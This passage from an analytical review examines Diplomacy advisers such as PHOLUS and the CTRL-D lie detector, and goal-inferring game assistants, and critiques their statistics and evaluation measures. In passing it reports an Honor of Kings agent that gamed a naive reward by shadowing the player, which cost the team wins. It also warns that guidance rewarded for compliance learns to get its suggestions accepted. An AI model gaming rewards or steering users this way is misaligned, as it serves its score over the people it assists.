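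An adviser can also avoid the problem by predicting what other players will do and leaving the choice of moves to the player. A forecast that Russia will probably enter Galicia is useful to Austria's player whether they want to fight Russia or make peace with it. ALLAN-DIP's *chiron_utils*, a software collection for building Diplomacy advisers, includes programs that partly work this way. One gives a language model the board, the message history and Cicero's predictions of the opponents' orders, and has it write a commentary for the player. None of the advisers described there takes a stated goal as input, but a player can apply a forecast, unlike a recommended move, to a goal the software never received.

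### Warning a player about a proposal

CTRL-D warns a player about possible deception instead of suggesting a move. Wongkamjan and colleagues built this lie detector in 2025 with Cicero's value function. Its name is short for "counterfactual RL against deception" (RL is reinforcement learning, which Cicero used to learn its estimates). They want it to create "friction", a small interruption that makes a person stop and think before accepting an offer.

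One example shows how a warning could help a player. Italy told France that it would move its army from Tyrolia to Munich. France believed this and planned its turn accordingly, but the Italian army didn't go. France lost Burgundy to Germany, and then Marseilles. If France had doubted the message, it could have defended Burgundy.

CTRL-D judges a message by its wording and by its bait, switch and edge, which together show whether an offer seems too good to be true. Take England's offer to support the German fleet into Sweden, with constructed values on a scale from 0 to 100:

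| Germany's move | England's move | Value to Germany | Value to England |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Sweden | Supports it, as promised | 24 | 20 |
| Its own plan | Gives the promised order anyway | 18 | not needed |
| To Sweden | Breaks the promise | 13 | 22 |
| Its own plan | Breaks the promise | not needed | 17 |

The bait is 24 − 18 = 6, Germany's gain if the offer is honest. The switch is 24 − 13 = 11, Germany's loss if it goes to Sweden and England doesn't help. The edge is 22 − 17 = 5, England's gain from luring the fleet away. All three are positive, so the offer is attractive to Germany but dangerous to accept, and England gains by making it in bad faith.

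The three numbers leave out an important comparison between cheating and honesty. The edge only compares a successful trick with a failed one. In the table, England gets 22 by breaking its promise and 20 by keeping it, so it has a reason to cheat. If the 20 were 25, England would lose 3 points by cheating and Germany could relax, but the bait, switch and edge would be the same. This omission matters less if England would probably prefer the move that CTRL-D assumes it makes when cheating, because that move already reflects the temptation. A fourth number, England's value from cheating minus its value from keeping its word, would measure the temptation directly.

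### How many lies it catches

On the 1,000 test messages from human games, Wongkamjan and colleagues compared CTRL-D with the language model Llama, used in two ways, and with an older neural network that works from the conversation and the balance of power between the players:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D, with errors in the extracted moves corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
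| Llama, asked directly whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, comparing the message with the orders Cicero predicts | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Older neural network | 0.263 | 0.171 |

Since 8% of the messages were lies, a program that raised warnings at random would have a precision of about 0.08. Llama did only slightly better than that when asked directly.

CTRL-D's precision of 0.950 comes from only 20 warnings, 19 of which were right, so the true figure could easily be as low as 0.75. The value function's contribution is also unclear, because Wongkamjan and colleagues don't compare CTRL-D with a version that sees only the wording, and the hand-annotated part of its training data contained just 28 proposals. The older network's low scores suggest that text alone isn't enough, but that network differs from CTRL-D in other ways.

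In the twelve games from which the messages came, a typical player received about 206 messages, including ten lies. At the rates in the test, CTRL-D would warn that player about two or three of the lies and raise a false alarm once in every four or five games. The directly questioned Llama would catch five or six of the lies but would also flag nearly 90 honest messages, so many that players would soon stop reading its warnings.

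CTRL-D is clearly the more usable of the two, though it isn't what its makers set out to build. Their stated goal was to maximise recall, flagging anything that *might* be deceptive and letting the player judge. They ended up with a detector whose warnings are rarely wrong but which misses about three lies out of four. They argue that players can at least trust the warnings they get. That is reasonable, but a player who comes to rely on those warnings may wrongly treat the absence of one as a sign that an offer is safe.

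The second test used a much larger collection, Meta's archive of 40,000 games. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages it examined, and human reviewers judged 72.7% of its warnings correct. Llama's second method, which compares messages with Cicero's predicted orders, flagged 6.6%, and 28.2% of its warnings were correct.

The two tests count different things as a lie, so the fall from 0.950 to 0.727 doesn't necessarily mean that CTRL-D did worse on new data. In the first, a message was a lie if its sender had said so. Nobody had labelled the lies in Meta's archive, so the reviewers compared what senders promised with the orders they finally gave. This tests for broken commitments, which the 2024 study found overlap very little with lies. A player who made an honest promise but broke it to deal with an emergency would count as a liar only in the second test.

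Because the labels are missing, the archive also has no recall figure. If about 5% of its messages were deceptive, as in the annotated human games, CTRL-D found roughly a fifth of them (1.4% × 0.727 ÷ 5%). This is close to its recall in the first test, though this rough estimate mixes the two definitions.

### Whose plan does the detector use?

The bait and the edge both depend on *x*, the move the recipient would have made without the message. The archived games contain no initial orders, so Wongkamjan and colleagues drew *x* from Cicero's policy, its set of probabilities over possible moves. They describe *x* as roughly the best action from the recipient's point of view. Both calculations therefore use a strong move in place of the one the person intended.

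Cicero's plan may be a fair approximation of an expert's plan, but a beginner's plan is likely to be much worse, which makes CTRL-D's numbers wrong. Suppose the German player in the Sweden example is a beginner whose plan was worth 12, while Cicero's is worth 18. The real bait is 24 − 12 = 12 rather than 24 − 18 = 6, so the offer is twice as tempting to this player as CTRL-D calculates.

The error is worse when Cicero would have gone to Sweden anyway. Then *x* is the move England proposes, so the bait and the edge are both zero, as if England's message had changed nothing. But the beginner hadn't considered going to Sweden until England suggested it, and may now be walking into a trap. Only the switch would still indicate the danger, because it doesn't involve *x*.

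All three numbers measure expected score, which may not be what the player values most. A German player who cares more about keeping England as an ally than about a few points might knowingly accept a risky offer to show trust. A warning could still be useful to that player, who may not have realised how large the risk was. But it would be a mistake to count the decision to go ahead as a failure to heed good advice.

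Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D only on finished games. They hoped to try it with people during play, but no such trial seems to have appeared since. So it isn't known whether players who get a warning would re-examine the offer, ignore the warning, or become suspicious of everyone. Suspicion of everyone would hurt a player, because players need one another's help to do well. In the first test, CTRL-D's one false alarm was about a promise to Russia that Germany later kept. A Russian player who acted on that warning might have lost a useful partner.

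In a live game, a record could at least replace the guess about *x*. The players in the PHOLUS games entered their planned moves before they started talking. A detector running alongside PHOLUS could take those moves as the recipient's plan and calculate the bait and the edge for the actual player.

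## Did the advice help the players?

The advice may have helped players gain territory, but the PHOLUS trial was too small to show that it did. Gu and colleagues found that players did slightly better on turns when they received suggested moves, and best when they received suggested messages as well. They don't say how uncertain these differences are, and a rough calculation suggests that luck could explain them. The trial gives firmer evidence that novices followed much more of the move advice than experienced players did.

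### Twelve games and four advice settings

The trial consisted of twelve games with 41 human players, 1,070 player turns and 117 hours of play. Each game had two to five people, and Cicero filled the other seats. The experienced players came from two Diplomacy websites and from in-person tournaments. The novices came from university board-game clubs, had never played Diplomacy and didn't know its rules. Players received a $70 gift card per game, plus up to $29 depending on performance.

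Every turn, the researchers drew one of four settings at random for each player:

- no advice
- message advice
- move advice
- both

They repeated the draw every turn, so each player had some turns with advice and some without. A difference between the settings is therefore unlikely to come from stronger players ending up in one group.

The number of turns is a little puzzling, because only about 700 ten-minute turns fit in 117 hours. Many turns may have ended early, or the total may include Cicero's turns or the short phases in which players retreat beaten units and build new ones.

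Cicero won eight of the twelve games. If each person filled one seat, Cicero held 43 of the 84 seats and would have won about six games by chance. In the 2024 study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, where nobody had an adviser, it won 20 of 24. People may have resisted Cicero better when it advised them, but it failed to win only four games in each study, too few for a useful comparison.

### What a turn's advice was worth

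To estimate the effect of the advice, Gu and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the number of supply centres that a player gained or lost in each turn:

change in centres = b₀ + b(power) + b(experience) + b(advice setting) + b(turn) × turns played

Each *b* is a number chosen to bring the predictions close to the real changes. The researchers also used regularisation, a penalty on large values of *b*, which makes the estimates less sensitive to chance patterns but also pulls them towards zero. They give a figure for only one of the advice settings and show the others in a chart:

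| Advice setting | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | About −0.05 |
| Messages only | Negative |
| Moves only | Slightly positive |
| Moves and messages | The highest of the four |

A coefficient of −0.05 centres per turn adds up to a difference of 0.7 of a centre over 14 turns, a typical length for games in this format. That difference would matter to a player who starts with three centres.

The paper's text gives no standard errors or confidence intervals, but we can estimate them roughly. With 1,070 turns and four settings, each setting covers about 270 turns. The change in a player's centres per turn could plausibly have a standard deviation of 0.7, if the count usually stays the same and sometimes moves by one or two. The average over 270 turns would then have a standard error of 0.7/√270, or about 0.04, which puts the estimate of −0.05 little more than one standard error from zero. The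 true uncertainty is probably larger, because turns in the same game depend on one another.

Diplomacy results are noisy even over many more games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that a program averaged a score of 26.6% in 116 games against people, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

Suggested messages were associated with worse results when players received them alone, but with better results when players also had move advice. One possible reason is that the messages support whatever orders a player has entered, so they may help a player with poor orders promote a poor plan, and a player who has just adopted Cicero's moves promote a good one. The 2024 study also found that Cicero's messages are not very persuasive. But chance also tends to produce small effects that change sign from one setting to the next,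 and I wouldn't put much weight on any explanation until someone repeats the result.

### Advice in spring, gains in autumn

Supply centres change hands only once a year, after the autumn turn, as Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *No Press Diplomacy*. In spring a player can only move units into position. The regression relates each turn's gains to that turn's advice, so it doesn't count an autumn capture as a benefit of good advice in spring. By autumn, the player has probably drawn a different setting.

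Statisticians call this problem carry-over. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of it to Cochran in 1939. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a new pricing rule while its drivers are still where they went under the old one. Similarly, units in Diplomacy start each turn where the previous turn's orders left them.

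Suppose, for example, that advice in spring and advice in autumn each add 0.1 centres to the autumn result. A player with advice all year would gain 0.2 centres, or 0.1 per turn. The regression would estimate no effect in spring and an effect of 0.1 in autumn, an average of 0.05 per turn, which is half the actual benefit.

Players can also carry what they learn into later turns. A novice who sees PHOLUS use one unit to support another may do the same on the next turn without advice. Play on the turns without advice would then be better than in a game without an adviser, and the measured benefit of advice would shrink again.

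The shared board can distort the estimate in the other direction. Gray and colleagues describe Diplomacy as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is another's loss. If a player with advice takes a centre from a player without it, the regression records +1 for advice and −1 for no advice, a difference of two centres from one capture. If both players had received advice, the attack might have failed and neither would have gained anything. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) calls such effects between participants spillover. It is unclear whether carry-over or spillover was larger in the PHOLUS games, so the true benefit of steady advice could be above or below the estimate.

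### Did novices catch up with veterans?

Gu and colleagues conclude from the regression that novices with advice play as well as veterans (experienced players), because the negative coefficient for being a novice and the positive one for receiving both kinds of advice roughly cancel out. But the features they list include no term for the combination of novice and advice. The regression therefore estimates the same effect of advice for beginners and tournament players, and it can't show that beginners gain more. By this calculation, a veteran who received the same advice would still play better than the novice.

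They also report that in five games where novices received both kinds of advice, opponents eliminated only one player before the end, whereas they typically eliminate three or four in a single game. In the other four games, the novices ended with more centres than they started with.

This is encouraging for people who had never played before, but the comparison is rough. In the archive of about 156,000 human games that Paquette and colleagues assembled, the elimination rates of the seven powers add up to about 2.5 players per game, which is lower than three or four. If each of the five games had one novice, and novices were eliminated as often as the average player in the archive, at most one of the five would be eliminated about 40% of the time. Beginners facing Cicero should do worse than average, so the result is somewhat better than that figure suggests. But the trial's games lasted at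 most three hours, which left less time for a weak player to be eliminated.

It is also unclear what set these five games apart. With a new draw every turn, a novice who played 14 turns would have had a 98% chance of getting both kinds of advice at least once. If the five games are the ones with novices in them, there is no group of unadvised novices to compare them with. The claim that novices can sometimes beat experienced players with PHOLUS's help probably describes what happened in some games, but we don't know whether the novices would have lost those games without it.

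### How much advice players took

Novices accepted about a third of the move advice, and veterans accepted very little of anything:

| | Move suggestions | Accepted | Message suggestions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

Gu and colleagues don't define "accepted". It could mean that a player pressed a button to adopt the advice or that the player's final orders matched it. If each version that PHOLUS recalculates after a message counts as a separate suggestion, a player who sends six messages and then adopts the last version has accepted only one suggestion in six. Veterans may well send more messages than novices, which would then lower their acceptance rate even if both groups valued the advice equally.

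Veterans may also have accepted less advice because they had already entered the same orders. In the survey after the games, experienced players said that the move advice often matched their own moves. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that veterans thought the advice was bad.

Still, these explanations would have to account for a fivefold gap in how much move advice players took. Novices probably did take more, though the exact ratio may be wrong.

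The counts of novice advice don't match. The acceptance rates are based on 872 pieces of move advice for novices, but elsewhere Gu and colleagues report only 333 individual moves, in 134 sets. The larger number might include every recalculated version of the advice and the smaller one only a single version per turn, but the paper doesn't confirm this. It's therefore unclear whether the acceptance rates and the agreement figures below describe the same advice.

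### Agreement and equivalence

The researchers also compared the player's orders with PHOLUS's suggestions directly. If *x* is the player's set of orders in a turn and *y* is the suggested set, then

Agreement = |x ∩ y| / |x|

Equivalence = 1 if x = y; otherwise 0

Agreement is the share of the player's orders that also appear in the advice, while equivalence requires every order to match. Take an invented turn for a German player with four units, and assume that the advice stays the same throughout:

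| Unit | Initial order | Advice | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army in Munich | To Burgundy | Hold | Hold |
| Army in Berlin | To Silesia | To Silesia | Hold |
| Army in Kiel | To Holland | To Holland | To Holland |
| Fleet in Denmark | To Sweden | To Sweden | To Sweden |

Three of the four initial orders match the advice, so agreement is 0.75 and equivalence is 0. The player then changes two orders, after which the army in Munich follows the advice and the army in Berlin no longer does. Three of the four orders still match, so both scores stay the same.

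A measure of switching would detect the change in Munich. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the system's, from the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which people switched to the system's decision. In the example, the player disagreed about one unit and then switched, so the switch fraction is 1/1. Gu and colleagues' agreement score is an agreement fraction.

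For novices, average agreement was 80% at the start of a turn and average equivalence was 46%. By the end of the turn, agreement had fallen by 10% and equivalence by 8%. If these are percentage points, agreement ended at about 70% and equivalence at about 38%. The fall in equivalence would then be about 11 of the 134 sets.

Gu and colleagues take the fall in agreement as a sign that novices didn't follow the advice blindly. The final level of agreement is better evidence for this, because about six in ten sets of novice orders differed from the advice in at least one order at the end of the turn. The fall might come partly from changes in PHOLUS's advice. If the final orders were compared with the latest version of the advice, agreement could drop even though the player's orders stayed the same.

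None of this shows that novices were right about which suggestions to reject, because the trial didn't measure how good each suggestion was.

### Influence or shared first ideas?

An initial agreement of 80% is surprisingly high for people who had just learned the rules. Gu and colleagues describe this agreement as alignment between the advice and the novices' "initial idea for moves", which suggests that the novices thought of these moves themselves. But Gu and colleagues don't say exactly when the first suggestion appeared. If novices could see it before entering their orders, they may have copied it.

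Earlier research gives a rough idea of how often a program's orders would match a player's without advice. Paquette and colleagues trained a program called DipNet on human games and tested how well it predicted people's orders in other games. It predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when given the player's preceding orders for the same turn, and 47.5% when it used its own predictions of those orders instead. It predicted a player's complete set of orders for a turn 23.5% of the time. Gray and colleagues later raised the 61.3% figure to 62.9%.

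The novices' first orders therefore matched Cicero's advice more often than DipNet's predictions matched the orders of the people it was built to imitate. This suggests that the novices were influenced, either by advice already on the screen or by habits they had picked up on earlier turns.

The novices' agreement with the advice isn't conclusive evidence that they copied it, because their sets of orders were small. The sets averaged about 2.5 orders (333/134), though every power starts with three or four units. Either the novices had often lost units, or the figures include retreats and builds, where a player may have only one or two sensible options. In both cases, agreement would be high even if nobody copied the advice.

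The trial's turns without move advice could help settle the question. Cicero could have worked out its suggestions on those turns without showing them, and the researchers could have checked how often the novices' first orders matched. If the hidden advice had also matched 80% of the novices' orders, shared first ideas would be the better explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using the decisions of a control group without AI to estimate how far people accept advice.

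### The messages players sent

Some players sent messages very close to the suggested ones. In one case, PHOLUS suggested "bounce in Galicia again?" and the player wrote the same question as a full sentence. (A bounce is when two units move to the same region and block each other, sometimes by arrangement.) The two messages had a SMATCH overlap of 0.74.

Gu and colleagues conclude from many high scores that players often sent minor variations on the advice. If so, message advice influenced players more than its acceptance rates of 3.4% and 6.3% suggest. However, they don't report how many pairs scored highly, and a player who never looked at the suggestion would probably write about the same units and regions.

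The scores may not all be reliable. The German refusal that scored 0.56 in the earlier examples scores 0.72 in another version of the paper. That version also has an example with a score of 1.58, although SMATCH can't exceed 1.

The Italian player's case is easier to interpret. The advice was to send Russia an excuse, but the player asked Turkey for support instead. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept Warsaw. The suggested and actual messages had an overlap of 0.

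This was good play, and the suggested message had no obvious part in it. The regression groups turns by the advice a player received, whether or not the player used it, so Warsaw's survival counts in favour of a setting with message advice even though the player rejected that advice. Comparing by setting is still sensible. Players choose which advice to follow, so comparing only the turns when they followed it would bring back the differences between players that the random draw was meant to remove. But because the comparison includes turns when players ignored the advice, the coefficients can't show *how* the advice helped.

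### Does just reading advice help?

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim: "Just reading advice can be advantageous, even if players do not follow it." In the version published in 2025, Gu and colleagues credit the "mere presence of advice" instead. The idea is plausible, since a suggestion might draw attention to a threat the player hadn't noticed, or show a novice that two units can work together. Some players said in the survey that the move advice gave them "some interesting ideas".

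The trial doesn't establish that the advice helped players when they didn't follow it. The argument seems to be that players rejected most of the advice and still did better on turns when they had it. But novices accepted almost a third of the move advice, and the accepted suggestions alone could account for a small average gain. The researchers would need to show a gain that didn't come from following the advice. They also had no record of whether players read a suggestion before rejecting it.

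The result for message advice even counts slightly against the claim. Players accepted very few suggested messages, so turns with only message advice come closest to testing the effect of seeing advice without following it. The coefficient for those turns was negative, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that reading advice is harmful.

### An adviser for intentions, scored by territory

Gu and colleagues call for attention to player intention, but their main evidence that PHOLUS helps is that players gained more supply centres. Acceptance, agreement and equivalence add some information about how far players followed the advice, but they do not measure whether it served the players' aims.

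Supply centres are a reasonable measure for part of the paper's argument. A beginner's territory is clearly relevant to whether they can compete with an expert, and the players had a financial reason to care about performance. The measure works less well for players who put an alliance ahead of their own gains, because the regression counts a captured centre as a success even if the attack lost the player an ally.

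The researchers had some of the data needed to judge whether the advice helped, including the players' initial orders and messages. They also asked players in a survey to rate how helpful the two kinds of advice were, but the paper summarises the answers without giving the ratings. No survey question was directly about whether the advice fitted the player's aims. The players' complaints about advice that ignored their alliances came from free comments.

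## Which other systems model a player's goals?

PHOLUS can't work from a high-level goal, and Gu and colleagues leave that to future work. Other researchers have built several helpers that estimate what a person wants and act on that estimate. In the few tests with real people, helpers with a model of the person's goals or next actions mostly did better than simpler ones. However, the researchers usually chose the goal, so we know much less about how such helpers would do with players who set their own.

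### Inverse planning

Inverse planning works back from a person's actions to the goals that would explain them, as in the earlier example of the key and the exit. Its use in games goes back decades. *CAPIR* (2012), which describes an early game helper, cites a 1998 paper on recognising a player's plan in an adventure game.

The helper needs a list of possible goals, a starting probability for each, and an assumption about how people act. The usual assumption is that people act roughly sensibly, so they tend to take short routes to their goal but sometimes take longer ones. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, express this as a formula. In simplified form, the probability that a person with goal *g* takes action *a* is

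P(a | g) = exp(−β·C(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β·C(b, g))

where C(a, g) is the expected cost of reaching *g* after starting with *a*, and the sum covers every available action *b*. The number β stands for the person's skill. At zero they act at random, and at high values they almost always take the cheapest route. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each goal, with a sum over every goal *h* on the list:

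P(g | a) = P(a | g)·P(g) / Σ P(a | h)·P(h)

Suppose a player in a maze wants either a yellow gem or a blue one, and reaches a junction. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Steps to the yellow gem | Steps to the blue gem |
|---|---|---|
| After turning left | 4 | 7 |
| After turning right | 6 | 5 |

With β = 0.5, a player who wants the yellow gem turns left with probability exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−3)) = 0.73. One who wants the blue gem turns left with probability 0.27. If the helper started at 50% for each gem and the player turns left, the chance of yellow rises to

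(0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

If the player makes a second choice that favours yellow just as strongly, it rises to 0.88.

Suppose the helper has time to open one door. The yellow door leads only to the yellow gem and would save six steps if the player wants that gem. The shared door is on the way to both gems and would save five steps in either case. After one left turn, the probability that the player wants the yellow gem is 0.73, so the yellow door saves 0.73 × 6 = 4.4 steps on average and the shared door is better. After two left turns, the yellow door saves 5.3 steps on average and is better. A helper that acted only on the most likely goal would open the yellow door after the first turn, when the shared door would still save more steps on average.

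The helper becomes confident faster when it assumes the player is more skilled. With β = 2, a single left turn makes yellow 98% likely, compared with 55% when β = 0.1. *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction* (2019), which describes a helper for a turn-based game with several ways to win, assumes that the player acts as optimally as possible. This assumption suits an expert better than a beginner, who may have turned left after misreading the map.

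### Adding what the player says

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a helper called CLIPS that infers a person's plan from their words as well as their actions. It assumes that the person has a joint plan for themselves and the helper, carries out their own part and mentions some of the rest. For each possible plan, a language model estimates how likely the person would be to say what they said. CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with the probabilities of the person's actions.

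In one puzzle, the player asks for a red key but needs two red keys to reach the red gem. CLIPS infers which gem the player wants and fetches both keys, while a helper that took the request literally would fetch only one.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with doors, keys and gems, and on 25 tasks in a simulated home. They assigned the goals and hid them from the helper, and a program played the part of the person. These are the results for the gem puzzles:

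| What the helper used | Probability it gave the true goal | Length of the resulting plan, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 |
| The literal instruction, carried out efficiently | Not applicable | 1.55 |

Guessing among the four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so actions alone added little. This is partly due to the puzzles, in which the researchers deliberately varied how much the actions and words revealed, but orders in Diplomacy may be just as ambiguous without the messages. PHOLUS receives both orders and messages but has no list of goals to test them against.

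A hundred people also judged what the player wanted in some of the gem puzzles. On average they gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, slightly less than CLIPS did, and their judgments correlated with its estimates at 0.93. The study shows that CLIPS infers a player's goal much as human observers do, but because these people weren't playing, it doesn't show that players would find CLIPS helpful.

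CLIPS also updates its estimates using the person's actions and words, but not its own actions. Otherwise, a helper that has done nothing so far might treat its own inactivity as part of the joint plan and conclude that the person wants something that requires no help. Any adviser could make this kind of mistake, and one for Diplomacy would need a similar precaution. If a novice copies a suggested attack on Germany, the adviser shouldn't take the attack as independent evidence that the novice wants to fight Germany.

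### Goals too numerous to list

CLIPS checks every goal on its list, which is practical with four gems but not with all the houses someone might build in the block-building game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Its neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location rather than comparing whole houses. The network also predicts what the player will do next, and during training the assistant uses both predictions to search for useful actions. The assistant earns a point for each correct block it places or removes and loses one for each mistake.

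The assistant can often help before it has much information about the house. For example, once the player has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig out the inside. It can't help with decorations until the player has revealed more about the house.

In the test with people, the researchers assigned each of 16 players a house and displayed it to them as a transparent blueprint that the assistant couldn't see. Each player built the same house five times: once for practice, then in random order alone and with three different assistants. They rated each assistant's helpfulness out of 5:

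| Assistant | Average rating | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Program that imitated a human assistant | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

Players also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. In a larger test with a simulated player, AssistanceZero cut the player's block actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. The imitating assistant cut them only to 241.

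The goal model probably helped, but predicting the goal wasn't enough by itself. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants with PPO, a standard learning method that doesn't plan ahead. The best of these built only 7.2% of the house. When the researchers gave the same design extra training in predicting the goal, it built only 2.8%. Predicting the goal seems to have helped only an assistant that learned by planning with the prediction.

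### Goals that players chose

In all these tests, success meant helping with a goal that the researchers had assigned. For *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead asked players what they wanted from Honor of Kings, a five-against-five game much like Dota 2. Thirty experienced players could each vote for up to five goals from a list of eight, or add their own. Winning was among the five most popular goals, but a high MVP score, which rates a player's own performance, received more votes. The other three were taking part in more of the action, having more highlight moments and collecting more resources.

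The researchers then trained teammate agents to help with the four goals other than winning, while still trying to win. They didn't try to infer what each individual wanted, so a player who cared only about winning would get the same help as one who wanted highlights.

At first sight, the agents could simply earn a reward whenever the player did well on one of the four goals. In simulated games, an agent trained this way followed the player around all the time, and its team won far fewer games. The reward had given the agent credit for things that the player would have achieved anyway. Gao and colleagues solved this by first training a network to predict how well a player would do with ordinary teammates, which care only about winning. They then rewarded the agent for the difference, which they call human gain:

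gain = expected goal score after the agent's action − expected goal score with ordinary teammates

For example, if a player would normally collect five units of resources but collects seven because the agent leaves a monster for them to kill, the gain is two. The gain is zero if the player would have collected seven anyway. The persuasion measure in the 2024 study of Cicero uses initial orders as a similar baseline.

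The same 30 people then played 20 matches each. Their four teammates were either the new agents or ordinary ones called Wukong, and the researchers didn't tell them which. Half of the participants ranked in the top 1% of players and the other half in the top 30%:

| | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with new agents | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
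| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Rating of the gaming experience (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

With the new agents, the weaker group did better on all four goals than the stronger group did with Wukong. Both groups won slightly less often with the new agents than with Wukong. If each person played ten matches with each kind of teammate, the stronger group won eight fewer games out of 150 and the weaker group six fewer, so luck could explain the difference. But the new agents also won slightly less often in simulation, where each kind of agent played 10,000 games, so they probably do lower the win rate a little.

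The instructions may have widened the gap in ratings. They told players that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, whichever agents they played with, but only the new agents had been trained to do this. Players who believed the instructions would therefore have been disappointed by Wukong.

Gao and colleagues mainly measure goal attainment, which is how far a player gets towards a particular goal. This can capture fit better than a win rate if the goal is the player's own. The Honor of Kings goals come close to meeting that condition because the participants voted for them, though as a group. In Diplomacy, a researcher could ask a player at the start whether they wanted to keep an alliance with Germany, then count how many turns it lasted.

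### Guidance towards someone else's goal

A system can model intentions in detail without modelling the player's. In Dungeons & Dragons, players say what their characters do in a shared story, and a Dungeon Master narrates the world and leads them through a planned adventure. In *I Cast Detect Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write the Dungeon Master's guidance. Their system models the Dungeon Master's intent, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they don't explicitly model what the players intend.

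For instance, if the Dungeon Master wants the players to discover goblins, they might describe movement in the bushes. A player who hears this will probably attempt a perception check, a dice roll that decides whether their character notices something.

The researchers used GPT-3 to infer from transcripts of real games what the Dungeon Master wanted the players to do. Human judges found 85% of these inferences reasonable. The researchers also trained a model to predict which check a player would attempt after hearing a piece of narration. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 76% for people. During training, the guidance model received a reward of 1 if the predicted check matched the intended one, and 0 otherwise.

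The judges assessed whether each passage was fluent, fitted the story and led to the intended action. By their assessment, the model trained this way wrote almost three times as many passages that met all three criteria as a model without intents or predictions. Nobody played a live game with the model. Instead, another program predicted how players would react, and the judges guessed.

Scoring guidance by whether players do what the Dungeon Master intended measures influence on the players rather than whether the guidance fits their goals. This makes sense for a Dungeon Master, whose job includes leading players through the story. But guidance that gets players to fight goblins scores the same whether they were eager to fight or would rather have gone straight to town. An adviser rewarded this way would learn to get its suggestions accepted.

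### Do goal models help real people?

The Minecraft study is fairly good evidence that they can. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller study that also supports this, and it comes closer to testing goal inference itself. Its helper assists a person doing chores in a virtual home, such as setting a table. A neural network proposes 20 possible goals, and inverse planning removes those that don't fit what the person has done. The helper then looks for a subtask that is likely to be useful. If it has inferred that the person needs plates but not which table they are for, it hands the plates to the person.

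Ten people took part in 40 trials, working either alone or with one of three helpers. NOPA allowed for uncertainty about the person's goal, the second helper acted only on the most likely goal, and the third pursued a random goal. NOPA saved the most time, followed by the second helper and then the third, the same order as with a simulated person. The researchers again assigned the goals, and ten people are too few to tell how large the benefit would usually be.

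In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had 66 people play a cooperative cooking game with three AI partners. The partners could see only the area around them, so they often lost sight of the human. People scored highest with PIP, a partner that predicts the human's location and next action, and most often ranked it first.

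"Intention" here means the next few actions, since everyone in the kitchen has the same goal. PIP was also trained differently from the other two partners, but tests with simulated partners separate the effect of its predictions from the effect of its training. In one kitchen, adding the predictions to the new training method raised the average score from 181.6 to 249.0. That is strong evidence that predicting a partner's behaviour is useful, but the study doesn't test whether an AI can work out what someone wants.

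People also benefit when they can work out what the AI intends. *The Convention Gap* (2026) examines a cooperative card game that people played with three AI partners, only two of which choose their hints by reasoning about intent. If people had relied only on the hints' literal content, 38–41% of the cards they played would have failed, whichever partner they had. The actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% with one partner to 34.4% with another. People evidently inferred more from some partners' hints than their literal content.

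Other recent evaluations of game companions and coaches don't isolate the value of a goal model. *Socratic* (2025) describes an AI coach for two-person teams that learned from demonstrations labelled with the players' intents. Its randomised trial compared teams with the coach to teams without one, so any benefit might have come from having a coach at all. *LeagueBot* (2026) looks at whether a voice companion gives beginners at League of Legends cognitive and emotional support, which a companion might do well without knowing their aims. In one mode of the virtual-reality game in *What Can I Do for You*, players told the companion what to do, so it didn't need to infer what they wanted, but each command covered only one action.

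Goal models have therefore worked fairly well when the goal is concrete, fixed and easy to check, such as building a house or setting a table. None of these studies tested a helper that had to work out a goal the player had chosen freely and might change during the game.

### When the inferred goal is wrong

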